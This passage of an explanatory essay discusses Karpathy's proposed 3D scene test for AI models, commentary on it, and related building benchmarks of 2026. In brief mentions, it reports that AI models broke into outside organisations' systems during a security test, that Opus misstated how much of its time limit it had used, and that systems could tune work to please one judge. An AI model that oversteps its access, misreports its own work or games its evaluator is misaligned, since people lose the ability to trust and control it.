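5. Judges compare two scenes at a time without knowing which model made them, in random order, and follow the same camera route through both before exploring freely.

An AI judge may favour its own style even when the makers' names are hidden. Lin and colleagues hid the names but still ran this risk, because their judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also a contestant. Artificial Analysis reduces the risk in its office-work test by drawing judges from a panel of three models from different companies. Human judges avoid the problem but take longer, especially if each scene needs several minutes of exploring.

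Generating ten scenes from one passage with each of five models would cost up to $500. The same money would cover ten different passages, with one scene per model for each. Artificial Analysis does something similar in a test where models write web code that becomes a video, using each of 114 prompts once. Ten passages would average out luck about as well as ten runs of one passage, and would also show whether a model is good at building scenes in general or only at building hobbit houses.

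## How commentators received the idea

The press mostly covered Karpathy's scene as news about what Claude Opus 5 could do and paid little attention to his suggestion about testing. Benzinga followed its account of the scene with figures on AI and programming, such as Airbnb's statement that AI wrote 60% of its new code in the first quarter. InternetUA presented the scene as a sign of a new class of applications, then added that Anthropic had recently admitted that its models broke into the systems of three outside organisations during a security test.

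新智元 described Karpathy as joining a craze for making games with Opus 5. It also saw the craze as a prediction by Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, coming true early: that within ten years every pixel would be generated. The prediction doesn't fit Karpathy's scene very well, because Opus 5 generated code rather than pixels.

The Decoder came closest to discussing the scene as a test. It compared the run with the unicorn and the pelican, mentioned the browser games other people were making, and concluded that none of this produces hard benchmarks, calling them "vibe checks" instead. The summary above the article attributes that opinion to Karpathy, but the phrase is probably The Decoder's own, since it doesn't appear in the passages Benzinga quotes from his post or in InternetUA's long paraphrase. Karpathy would probably not mind the description, since Willison recorded him calling his own February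 2025 trial of Grok 3, which included the pelican, a "quick vibe check".

Named researchers seem to have said little about the proposal in August. Early that month, the newest of the 43 posts under Willison's Karpathy tag was a quotation from June. On 26 August, Willison (2026) was still using the pelican test, on two compressed copies of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. His silence doesn't mean he disagreed with the proposal, since he had told readers in July not to compare models by their pelicans.

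### The discussion on Hacker News

Karpathy's post started a long argument on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Some of the arguments are good, but the number of people on each side is weak evidence of expert opinion. Most people there write under pseudonyms, and readers can't check the experience they claim to have.

One commenter compared the discussion to people watching a dancing bear. Some complain that it dances badly, some are amazed that it can dance at all, and others expect bears to take over the dance business within a few years. These reactions are not evidence of whether Karpathy's task would make a good test.

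Supporters saw the scene's faults as an argument for the test. One wrote that a new benchmark should start with awful results and leave plenty of room to improve, as the pelican test did when most models failed it. Another thought that people comparing pelicans were now mostly arguing about taste.

A test ranks models only if better models do better at it, so awful early results aren't enough to show that it works. Willison's first post let readers compare 16 pelicans, but Karpathy showed one hobbit house.

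Karpathy's earlier writing suggests that the room for improvement could last. In a passage Willison quoted in November 2025, Karpathy argued that a model can practise a task if it can start afresh, make many attempts, and have each attempt scored automatically. Starting a 3D story afresh is easy, but Opus 5 took two hours to make one attempt, and no simple program can tell whether Bilbo's disappearance is shown correctly. Laboratories would therefore find it harder to train models for this task than for one with exact answers.

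That only partly answers the commenters who worried that companies would tune their models to such prompts, because a second model can act as the judge. According to 新智元, the investor Matt Shumer started the craze with a shooting game whose prompt already had one agent act as a critic and send back anything that fell short of a big-budget commercial game.

### A text that every model knows

Many commenters said Tolkien was an awkward choice for testing how a model turns words into pictures, because illustrators and film-makers have been doing that with his books for decades. One pointed out that Karpathy had given up the pelican test's main advantage, since Willison had picked a subject that hardly anyone had drawn. Another argued that Opus 5 didn't need the passage, and that just asking for the opening of *The Lord of the Rings* would probably have produced much the same scene.

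The ring can't have come from the passage, but one commenter compared the scene with the books and found that the house under a hill could have come from Tolkien himself rather than from Peter Jackson's films. The prologue of *The Lord of the Rings* mentions that hobbits like round doors and windows and that some of them live underground. *The Hobbit* describes Bilbo's home as a hole in a hill with a perfectly round front door. Opus 5's training data probably included all of this, along with the films and many fan drawings, and nobody can tell from the scene which of them it relied on.

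Anyone with $200 could test whether the passage mattered. They would run the task ten times with the passage and ten times with only the book's title, pair up the scenes, and ask a judge which scene in each pair was made with the passage. A judge who was guessing would get nine or more right only about 1% of the time, so a score that high would show that the passage made a difference.

Changing the passage would be easier. If it said that Bilbo lived in a lighthouse, a model that used the text would build a lighthouse, while one that relied on memory might build a green hill with a round door. Castillo's experiment with other animals and vehicles served a similar purpose for the pelican test. *August 2026.1* (nezhar, 2026) summarised that experiment for newsletter readers two days after Karpathy's post.

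Defenders of the scene replied that knowing what Bilbo's house looks like is very different from building it. One wondered how a model could get from film stills to the coordinates of a 3D mesh without reconstructing the picture. This is a fair point, because the scene's fame helps a model decide what to show but not where to put it. Opus 5, for example, placed a window at the wrong distance from the centre of the curved house.

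A famous text also makes the result easier to judge. People noticed the mistake about Bilbo's disappearance because they knew the story. With an unknown text, they would first have to read the passage carefully, though reading 185 words takes only about a minute.

The problem is therefore the choice of text, and a different text would fix it. Commenters suggested a very recent book, or part of an unreleased one set in a world that nobody has seen. One user tried about the first page and a half of *Neuromancer*, William Gibson's 1984 science fiction novel. The passage tests interpretation well because its first sentence compares the sky to a television screen, which a careless model might draw as an actual television above the harbour. Opus 5 refused to use Gibson's exact words because of copyright but still made a scene, which the user found interesting. The experiment is weak evidence of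 how models handle unfamiliar texts, since *Neuromancer* has inspired forty years of pictures of neon-lit cities.

The refusal points to a practical problem with using the newest books. They are the least likely to be in the training data, but nearly all are under copyright, so some models may refuse parts of the task that others accept. *The Lord of the Rings* is under copyright too, and one commenter warned that people who post such scenes risk heavy damages.

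A tester could avoid both problems by paying a writer for 200 new words. But once the passage was public, later models could train on it and on the scenes people had made from it. The tester would then need a new passage for each round, so results from different years would not be directly comparable the way Willison's pelicans are.

### Practice with three.js

Other commenters were suspicious of the library, three.js. One recalled that nearly all the demonstrations on the day Anthropic released Fable 5 used it, and concluded that Anthropic had trained its models for three.js and then asked early testers to show it off. If so, Karpathy's scene might show only that Opus 5 is good at writing three.js.

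A more ordinary explanation for all those demonstrations is that three.js is popular and well documented, and that, as The Decoder explains, a game built entirely from code fits in one HTML file that anyone can open. Models also choose the library without being told to. In *One-shotting a Raccoon Heist game using Claude Fable 5*, Willison (2026) asked for a 3D browser game without naming a library. He expected the model to pick three.js, and it did.

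Anthropic may still have trained for this kind of work in general, as Google did with SVG. When Anthropic announced Opus 5, it promised "much stronger visual outputs".

Several users replied that Claude models also do well with other tools. One had made animations in Python from raw meshes, and another praised the models' work in Blender. A developer had spent the weekend using Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 to move a browser game from three.js to ogl.js, a much smaller library. The move cut the graphics code from about 600 KB to 50 KB and the loading time from several seconds to about half a second.

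That is useful engineering, but the game already existed, so the models didn't have to arrange a scene, which was the hard part for the small models in *Autoregressive Mosaics*. Commenters reported conflicting experiences with layout. A 3D-printing hobbyist complained that Anthropic's best models misjudged whether objects would fit on the printer and needed several attempts at a simple slotted tray in OpenSCAD, a program that builds solid objects from code. Another commenter considered models pretty good at OpenSCAD.

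One commenter wanted to move the test from three.js to Blender, because professional animators have already shown how good a Blender film can be. Running the same passage in both would also show how much a model gains from practice with three.js. The library and the choice of Tolkien are both easy to change without giving up Karpathy's idea.

### A film takes longer to judge

The time and money the test takes are a more serious problem for the idea itself, because any rich passage will lead to a long run and a film that someone has to watch. Commenters who preferred the pelican argued that a general test should be quick and easy so that many people will try it. One disputed Karpathy's claim that such scenes are nearly free, and thought nobody would pay $10 for this one after the novelty wore off.

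Another commentator worried that the task requires a model to handle a lot of text at once, which would exclude many openly available models. That would be a loss, because Willison still finds the pelican test informative for the small models he runs on his laptop.

Judging would be slow as well. One commenter imagined a talk that showed Middle-earth films from 2026 to 2029 in order, as Willison has done with pelicans, and expected the audience to end up comparing screenshots. Thirty models, the number Willison counted in six months of releases, form 435 pairs. At five seconds per pair, a person could judge all the pelicans in 36 minutes, but watching both films in every pair would take 14.5 hours if each film lasted one minute.

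Some commenters also complained that they couldn't repeat the run because Karpathy hadn't published his prompt. One replied that another user had already posted something similar or better, so the wording probably didn't matter much. But anyone who wants to compare a new model's result with Karpathy's would still need his prompt.

Another test suggested in the same discussion is much easier to judge. One user had long asked models for a pinball game, and most of them included all the right parts but arranged them so that the game was unplayable. A wall blocked the launch chute, the flippers turned the wrong way, or the ball fell through a hole before it reached them. Opus 5 was the first model this user had seen succeed from a single request. Anyone can check a pinball game in a minute, and the result hardly depends on taste. But if the test only checks whether the game works, it will stop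 distinguishing between models soon after most of them can make one that does.

Willison later tried a test between the pelican and the hobbit house, though not as a reply to Karpathy. Using the free version of Claude, he asked Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 for a web page with a three-dimensional pelican riding a bicycle, and he called the result "a solid effort". His one-line prompt still requires the model to work in three dimensions, but it doesn't require the model to interpret a story, which is a large part of what Karpathy's task adds.

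### Whether a test should resemble real work

Some commenters rejected both the pelican and the hobbit house. One compared them to the puzzles Microsoft once set job applicants, such as how to move Mount Fuji, and wanted every test to start from a real use. Another recommended testing models on your own past work and recording cost, quality and speed. This is good advice for a company choosing a model, but it doesn't help outsiders much, because they can't see the company's work or repeat its test.

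Supporters of odd drawing tests replied that the drawing is only a proxy for general ability, and that the pelican test was informative as long as better models drew better pelicans. Karpathy's task is a more plausible proxy because a two-hour run with tools and repeated checking is much closer to how people used agents in 2026. However, nobody in the discussion had compared enough models to find out whether its results follow general ability.

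Game developers were among the least impressed. One former developer proposed counting the players who spend more than 15 minutes on an AI-made game, and didn't know of any that had kept even one player that long. This is a stronger objection to Karpathy's vision of worlds on demand than to his test, because even a dull world can show which model is better at building.

Willison made his own game with Fable 5 on 5 August. He gave the model two images from a joke he had posted in 2022 about a team of thieving raccoons and asked for a complete 3D game. He called the result "an impressive starting point" but "not a good game". The player collected loot alone, while the other two raccoons stood beside a dumpster as decoration.

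Two days later, Willison gave the same prompt to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In its game, the player has to rescue two crewmates from a museum and then stand on top of them to steal the Golden Sardine. Willison considered it significantly better because the model had understood that the team mattered. He made only one game with each model and used different harnesses, so chance or the harnesses could explain some of the difference. Still, a test like Karpathy's should reveal this kind of difference, which came from how well each model read a short text and is visible to a player within minutes.

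The complaint that AI-made games are poor may also soon be out of date. In *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, Willison (2026) wrote on 28 October that these games had reached a turning point, and credited Opus 5.5 with better 3D modelling among other improvements.

### The charge of promotion

The harshest comments were about Karpathy's job at Anthropic. One commenter accused him of giving up his role as a trusted voice to do the company's marketing. Another advised readers to treat him as a spokesman whenever he was quoted. He does have an interest beyond making Opus 5 look good, because Anthropic sells tokens. He was suggesting that people replace a prompt that a model can answer in about 1,200 tokens with a task that has a budget of a million.

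The first of these critics thought Karpathy had changed his story to suit his employer, and pointed out that he had recently said reliable agents were a decade away. The quotations that Willison collected don't support this very well. In October 2025 Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that agents able to work like an employee or an intern were about a decade away. Such agents would have to keep learning on the job, which writing a program in two hours doesn't require. He had also changed his mind about coding agents before he joined Anthropic in May. In February 2026 he wrote that they "basically didn't work" before December and had basically worked since.

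Defenders added that part of Karpathy's post described what the model couldn't do. This is only a partial defence, because he described the inability to watch videos and play games as a weakness of language models in general, which didn't make Anthropic look worse than its competitors. His remarks in October help him more, because one of his reasons for doubting agents then was that they weren't "multimodal enough".

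Karpathy could have answered much of the criticism by posting the same scene from an OpenAI or Google model, probably for about another $10 each. Willison made that comparison with his raccoons, and Anthropic's model lost. The charge of promotion is a reason to distrust one selected result, but it doesn't count against the idea, since anyone can try a similar task on a competitor's model.

Several developers had run into the weakness Karpathy described. One building motion-graphics software said that getting a model to check its own visual work was among the hardest problems, whereas ordinary code has automatic tests. Another had a small Qwen model at home that could make a video of its 3D scene but couldn't watch the video.

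Screenshots are enough for some jobs. One programmer sent a model pictures of faulty shadows until it fixed them, and the model then cut its shader code from over 1,500 lines to about 350. But a game developer thought that Opus, though it could take screenshots and see what was wrong, would fix one bug and stop without trying to make the whole game look good. If this is typical, letting a model watch its own film may not improve the film much.

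## Other open-ended building tests, July to December 2026

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of Karpathy's Middle-earth task on another company's model. One obstacle is that the prompt is unpublished, so anyone who tries has to guess the wording. But other people gave several models the same large building task in the second half of 2026, and researchers published benchmarks that score 3D code automatically.

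### One book, two models

The test closest to a rerun of Karpathy's also starts from a famous book. In *I gave Opus 5.5 one prompt and six hours*, Migdał (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 for a three.js visualisation of Italo Calvino's *Invisible Cities*, which describes 55 imaginary cities. In his prompt, which he published, he gave the models six hours, told them not to ask questions, and demanded a masterpiece. Unlike Karpathy, he supplied no text from the book, so the models had to know it or look it up.

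Astra worked for 53 minutes at medium effort, and its tokens cost about $10. Migdał was impressed that it worked at all, but complained about needless captions and visual noise. Opus 5.5 took 85 minutes, ran six subagents in parallel, and cost about $74. Migdał was "mesmerized" by its version, which shows the city of Isidora in 3D, lit up at night.

Opus had spent seven times as much money, which may partly explain its better result. The models also ran in different harnesses, and Migdał knew which model's work he was judging. Both models stopped before his six-hour limit, so the limit didn't equalise the time they used. Opus wrote that it had used roughly half of the six hours, which was wrong both by elapsed time and by its subagents' combined time of about seven hours.

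Two other people reached similar opinions of Astra. In early September, before Opus 5.5 came out, Shumer (2026) wrote in *My GPT-6 Astra Review* that he used Astra by default for almost everything but still turned to Claude for design and certain 3D tasks. In late October, Willison thought Astra could build a game but that its sense of fun didn't match Opus 5.5's, though he said he hadn't studied this exhaustively. Agreement among three people is better evidence than one opinion, but none of them compared the results blind.

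### The same games from successive models

The developer Senko Rašić has repeated his tasks far more often. *Vibecode Benchmarks* (Rašić, 2026) collects browser games that models built from a single request. The four tasks are a real-time strategy game, Minesweeper, a flight simulator, and a game like Minecraft with a world made of cubes. Between February and 22 September 2026 he added 44 games, 23 of them strategy games. Visitors can play each game and read its code.

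He posted the strategy prompt on Hacker News, where he writes as senko (2026). The player must be able to construct buildings, create units, gather resources and uncover the whole map, and the game must fit in one file. It needs no sound or computer opponent. Anyone can check those requirements by playing for a few minutes, which isn't true of a request to render a passage from Tolkien.

The prompt also asks for something like *WarCraft*, *StarCraft* or *Command & Conquer*, and a model can infer much of the design from those names. Hanselman (2026), in *The danger of glamourizing one shots*, made this objection about Minecraft and suggested describing the game without naming it. The complaint that every model knows Tolkien is similar. The objection matters less when comparing strong models, since all of them presumably know these games, but it makes the test a poor measure of how well a model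 can design something new.

For two Claude models Rašić lists cost and time for the same three games, all built in Claude Code at extra-high effort.

| Game | Opus 5, 25 July | Opus 5.5, 22 September |
|---|---|---|
| Flight simulator | $24, 90 min | $11, 46 min |
| Minecraft-like game | $19, 50 min | $14, 48 min |
| Strategy game | $21, 40 min | $14, 47 min |

The total cost fell from $64 to $39. Opus 5.5's token prices are 20% lower than Opus 5's, which alone would have cut the total to about $51. The other $12 must have come from using fewer tokens or getting more of them at a discount. But more than half of the saving came from the flight simulator, and with only one run per game, an unusually long run in July could explain much of it. The strategy game took seven minutes longer with the newer model.

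Comparisons between companies' models are less controlled. Rašić ran OpenAI's models in Codex, Kimi K3 in a harness called Pi, GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's website, and an earlier Kimi model without an agent harness. He also helped with some games, reporting one bug to Sonnet 5, which fixed it, and correcting syntax errors in Gemma's Minesweeper by hand. He notes these differences beside the games so that visitors can allow for them.

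The name of a harness can leave out much of how a game was built. In May, Rašić had Opus 4.8 build the strategy game in a Claude Code mode that organises many agents. He asked the model afterwards how it had divided the work. According to its answer, three agents each proposed a design, a fourth merged the proposals, six more wrote detailed specifications, and another combined those. The main agent then wrote about 2,400 lines and tested the game in a browser. Six reviewers flagged 19 faults, and 19 more agents each tried to disprove one. Sixteen of the faults were upheld, and the main agent fixed them. The run took 50 minutes and would have cost about $20 at list prices.

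Rašić called that game the best result so far. Two months later, Opus 5 built its version at extra-high effort for about the same cost. The collection has no scores, so visitors have to judge for themselves whether Opus 5's game is better. It also leaves out the comments Rašić makes when he posts each game on social media. One judge could play all 23 strategy games for five minutes each in just under two hours, but nobody seems to have done this and published the results.

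Opus 5.5's games cost less than Opus 5's, but Rašić's collection has no scores, so they could also be worse. Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), which tests ordinary web applications, gives some evidence that models can get cheaper without getting worse. It runs its leading models in one shared harness, OpenHands, and publishes a score, a cost and a time for each. On 3 December GPT-6.2 Astra scored 78.57% at $7.92 per test, about four fifths less than the $38.51 for the older GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 77.53%. Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 83.52% at $22.13, and GPT-6.2 Sol came within about four points of it at $3.23.

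Opus 5.5 scored 78.49% in the same test, about one point above GPT-6 Astra, at nearly the same cost. Migdał found a much larger gap between these two models. This may be because design counts for more in a visualisation of Calvino than in a web application, or because of the extra $64.

### Stricter rules for small tests

Someone who posts a single scene can choose the best of several attempts. *AI Shader Comparison*, a website from December 2026, forbids this. It asks models released since 2023 for a shader, a small program that runs on the graphics card and computes the colour of every pixel. The first prompt describes an endless city of neo-gothic towers half drowned in a stormy ocean, and the second is "Make it better".

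Each model gets up to four attempts and no error messages, and nobody may repair the code by hand. The result is the first attempt whose second shader compiles and shows something other than a uniform frame, "even if it barely resembles the prompt".

The rule prevents anyone from picking the prettiest picture, but it makes unreliable models look better than they are. A model whose shader works in only 30% of attempts has a 76% chance of getting one into the collection, where it appears beside shaders from models that never fail. Each model also runs at its highest effort setting, whatever that costs. As with Rašić's games, there is no score, and visitors compare two ten-second clips side by side.

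All the shaders on the site date from the same month, so old and new models went through the same procedure. This is an advantage over Willison's pelicans, which he generated over two years with different settings and rising expectations.

Small drawing tests are also still in use. Real Python, a site of programming tutorials, gives each new model five fixed prompts, with one try at each and no repairs. The first is "Write a Python turtle program that draws a python reading a book." The site's articles *Claude Fable 5.1 Draws a Python Reading a Book* and *GPT-6 Astra Draws a Python Reading a Book* both open with the resulting drawing.

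Python's turtle module moves a pen around the screen with commands such as "go forward 50 steps" and "turn left 90 degrees". A wrong turn displaces everything the pen draws afterwards, unless the program sends it to a fixed position, whereas a wrong coordinate in SVG misplaces one shape. The test therefore requires a model to keep track of where the pen is and which way it faces.

Some of Real Python's other prompts give firmer evidence than the snake, because the results depend less on opinion. One asks for a small command-line tool, and the site checks which Python features the model uses. Each feature was introduced in a known version of Python, so the code shows how modern the model's coding style is.

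On the same day in September, Willison (2026) asked the free version of Claude for a 3D pelican and ran his original pelican-on-a-bicycle prompt on Sonnet 5.5. The Sonnet run, at extra-high effort, cost 5.74 cents and took 41 seconds. The drawing got the frame, legs and chain right, but the pelican's helmet was misshapen.

### Ranking by votes

Peter Gostev has assembled more than 60 hard 3D prompts at Arena, the site formerly called Chatbot Arena. Having that many prompts helps with the largest weakness of Karpathy's task, that one passage can suit one model by luck. Arena also has an established way of turning opinions into a ranking.

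Arena rates AI models using its visitors' blind votes between pairs of answers. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one AI model beats another depends on the gap between their ratings. Willison's pelican leaderboard uses the same formula, but Arena fits all the votes at once, choosing the ratings that make them most probable, so the order of the votes makes no difference.

With two models the calculation is short. If A wins a share *p* of the votes against B, the gap between their ratings is

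*gap* = 400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Winning 60% of the votes gives a gap of about 70 points. After 100 votes, the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points either way, so the true gap could be from 0 to about 147 points. After 1,000 votes, the range narrows to about 49 to 92 points.

More votes reduce the uncertainty only if they bring in new scenes. Suppose models A and B each built one scene per prompt for 60 prompts, and visitors voted thousands of times on those 60 pairs. We would soon know which scene people preferred in each pair, but if A won 36 of the 60, its true win rate on prompts like these could still be anywhere between about 48% and 72%. Arena's usual method avoids this problem because visitors write their own prompts and the models generate new answers each time. This is practical when a reply takes seconds, but few visitors would wait two hours for a model to build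 a scene.

Votes also reflect what people notice. A visitor who looks at a 3D scene for 20 seconds from its starting position will reward good lighting but may never discover that the doors don't open.

### Demonstrations without a comparison

The most expensive projects of the period were not comparative tests. Shumer's shooting game, which started the craze in July, came from a prompt of only three paragraphs. According to 新智元, the first paragraph specifies a game at the level of *Call of Duty*, with every frame of big-budget quality. In the second, the main agent is instructed to give each part of the job to its own subagent and to keep repeating the cycle. The third makes another subagent the critic, which compares the work with a real commercial game, names the largest shortcoming and sends the work back, until all the agents are amazed by the result.

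This is a sensible way to get a better game, because a model told only to "make it good" can stop at the first version that runs. As a test, it has two problems. The model judges when its own work is good enough, so a model that applies a low standard finishes early and spends less. The prompt also sets no spending limit. A cycling race from the same week as the $423 game used 1.2 billion tokens and cost $863, but these costs don't show which model builds better games.

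Shumer published his prompt, so other people could have run it on several models with the same budget. 新智元 wrote that anyone who gives one prompt to both Opus 4 and Opus 5 will see an enormous difference in ability, but did not show results from such a comparison.

In other projects it is hard to say how much the model contributed. In *From Mammoth Motors to Cinematic Canvas*, Banagale describes rebuilding a chase from Mel Gibson's film *Apocalypto* in a browser, with figures made of simple shapes. Banagale used Fable 5, Opus 4.8, ChatGPT and Codex, watching each version and sending back notes. In one note, Banagale pointed out that a character's hair sometimes failed to cover the back of the head. The model traced this to the order in which the program painted the two shapes, which changed with the camera angle. The scene remains unfinished and can't be used to rank the four systems.

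Banagale found a way around the weakness Karpathy described, that models can't watch their own animations. In an earlier project, a flying car jerked its nose upwards when it took off, and Banagale had the program graph the car's angle, speed and height over time. A jerk that falls between two screenshots still shows up in the graphs or the data behind them, where a model can find it.

IBTimes UK's *AI Superstar Andrej Karpathy Lets Claude Write 45,000 Lines of Code* (2026) reported in late November that Karpathy had gone on to a larger project, in which Opus 5.5 built him an interactive map of the United States in the style of the strategy game *Civilization*. The build took seven hours and used 31 public data sources.

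The map has about eight times as much code as the Middle-earth scene and took three and a half times as long to make. These figures don't measure progress, because the model and the task both changed. The map is easier to check than the hobbit house because it has a right answer. Some areas are missing, and these are clearly errors rather than jokes. But Karpathy again showed only one result, from one of his employer's models.

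### Scoring the program as well as the picture

Formal benchmarks compare models on many tasks with fixed rules. *WorldCoder-Bench* (2026), published in June, has 2,026 tasks, each requiring a model to build an interactive world in three.js. The main difficulty is testing these worlds, because three.js draws onto a canvas, which the browser treats as a rectangle of pixels. A testing program can find a button on an ordinary web page and read its label, but it can't find a door or a ball on a canvas because it can read only the pixels' colours.

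The benchmark's checking system therefore runs each world and reads the program's state, without needing a picture. If a task asked for a bouncing ball, for example, a check could record the ball's height over time and confirm that each bounce was lower than the last. A pretty scene with a motionless ball would fail.

None of the nine leading models tested scored above 30% on the main set for verification coverage, which measures how much of the required behaviour the benchmark's checks confirmed. The researchers also had an AI agent inspect the results, and it passed 45.6% of the worlds that had done badly on those checks. Some of these disagreements may come from errors in the checks, since a program that looks for a ball's height has to find it in code that each model organises differently. Still, the disagreements are a reason to be cautious about judging such worlds by inspection alone,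 as people have done with nearly every demonstration since the unicorn.

*3DCodeVerse* (2026), from October, relies more on how the result looks. Its test of single objects has 100 three.js prompts, of which 21 are short, 17 moderately detailed and 62 very detailed. The researchers rebuild each program from scratch and give it zero if it fails. They then render the object from fourteen angles, so that the score doesn't depend on one camera position, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores it three times. People who compared pairs of results without knowing their origin generally agreed with the scores.

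That human check was necessary because in some runs Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the work both while the system was still improving it and at the end. A system that revises its work to score well with one judge should also get high final scores from that judge.

*3DCodeBench* compares human and automatic ratings of 3D objects made by 12 models. It converts people's preferences between pairs of objects into an Elo rating for each model, and uses SigLIP-2, an image-recognition model, to measure how similar each model's objects look to reference objects. The Elo ratings and similarity scores had a correlation of 0.964, close to the maximum of 1.

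This looks like permission to dispense with human judges, but the figure describes averages for 12 models of varied ability. A correlation shrinks when the models are more alike. If *r* is the correlation across the full range, and a smaller group of models has only a fraction *k* of the original spread in similarity scores, the correlation within that group is roughly

*r*′ = *kr* / √(1 − *r*² + *k*²*r*²).

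The correlation of 0.964 would fall to about 0.67 in a group of models with a quarter of the spread, so the automatic measure would be much less reliable for choosing among the best few models. People also voted only on scripts that ran, so frequent crashes did not lower a model's Elo rating.

Similarity scoring works only for tasks with an original to compare against, such as those in *GameReplica* (2026), where agents see only the pixels of a game and have to rebuild it. It can't score Karpathy's task because there is no correct picture of Hobbiton.

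Some faults can be found without comparing a scene to an original. Bakshi describes SceneEval, an earlier test of indoor scenes that separates what the prompt requires from the unstated expectations that objects rest on something, don't pass through each other, and leave room to walk. The floating windows on Bilbo's house break the first of these expectations, and a program could detect them in any scene.

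Games offer another kind of check, since a tester can play them. Backlist's *GameCraft-Bench* (2026) sets agents 140 tasks in Godot, a free game engine. Agents must deliver a complete project, which is checked through a replay of the gameplay. The best score in June was 41.5%, which left more room for improvement than the pelican test did by then. That score may now be out of date, since Willison places the turning point for games in October.

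More such tests are arriving quickly. Lin and colleagues cite benchmarks for physics simulations, moving scenes and reconstructed films, along with AA-3D, a test of interactive 3D work from Artificial Analysis. With a published scoring rule, two people who run the same test should get similar scores, but readers can't check the result themselves. Anyone can see that a pelican is facing the wrong way, but a reader would have to study the checks to understand what a score of 30% on 2,026 tasks means.

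Fixed checks also miss anything their designers didn't think of. GPT-5.6 Sol's raccoon game, which Willison preferred to Fable 5's, had a bug that put a giant floating eyeball above every raccoon's head. A program that tested only whether the player could rescue the crew and steal the sardine would still have passed the game.
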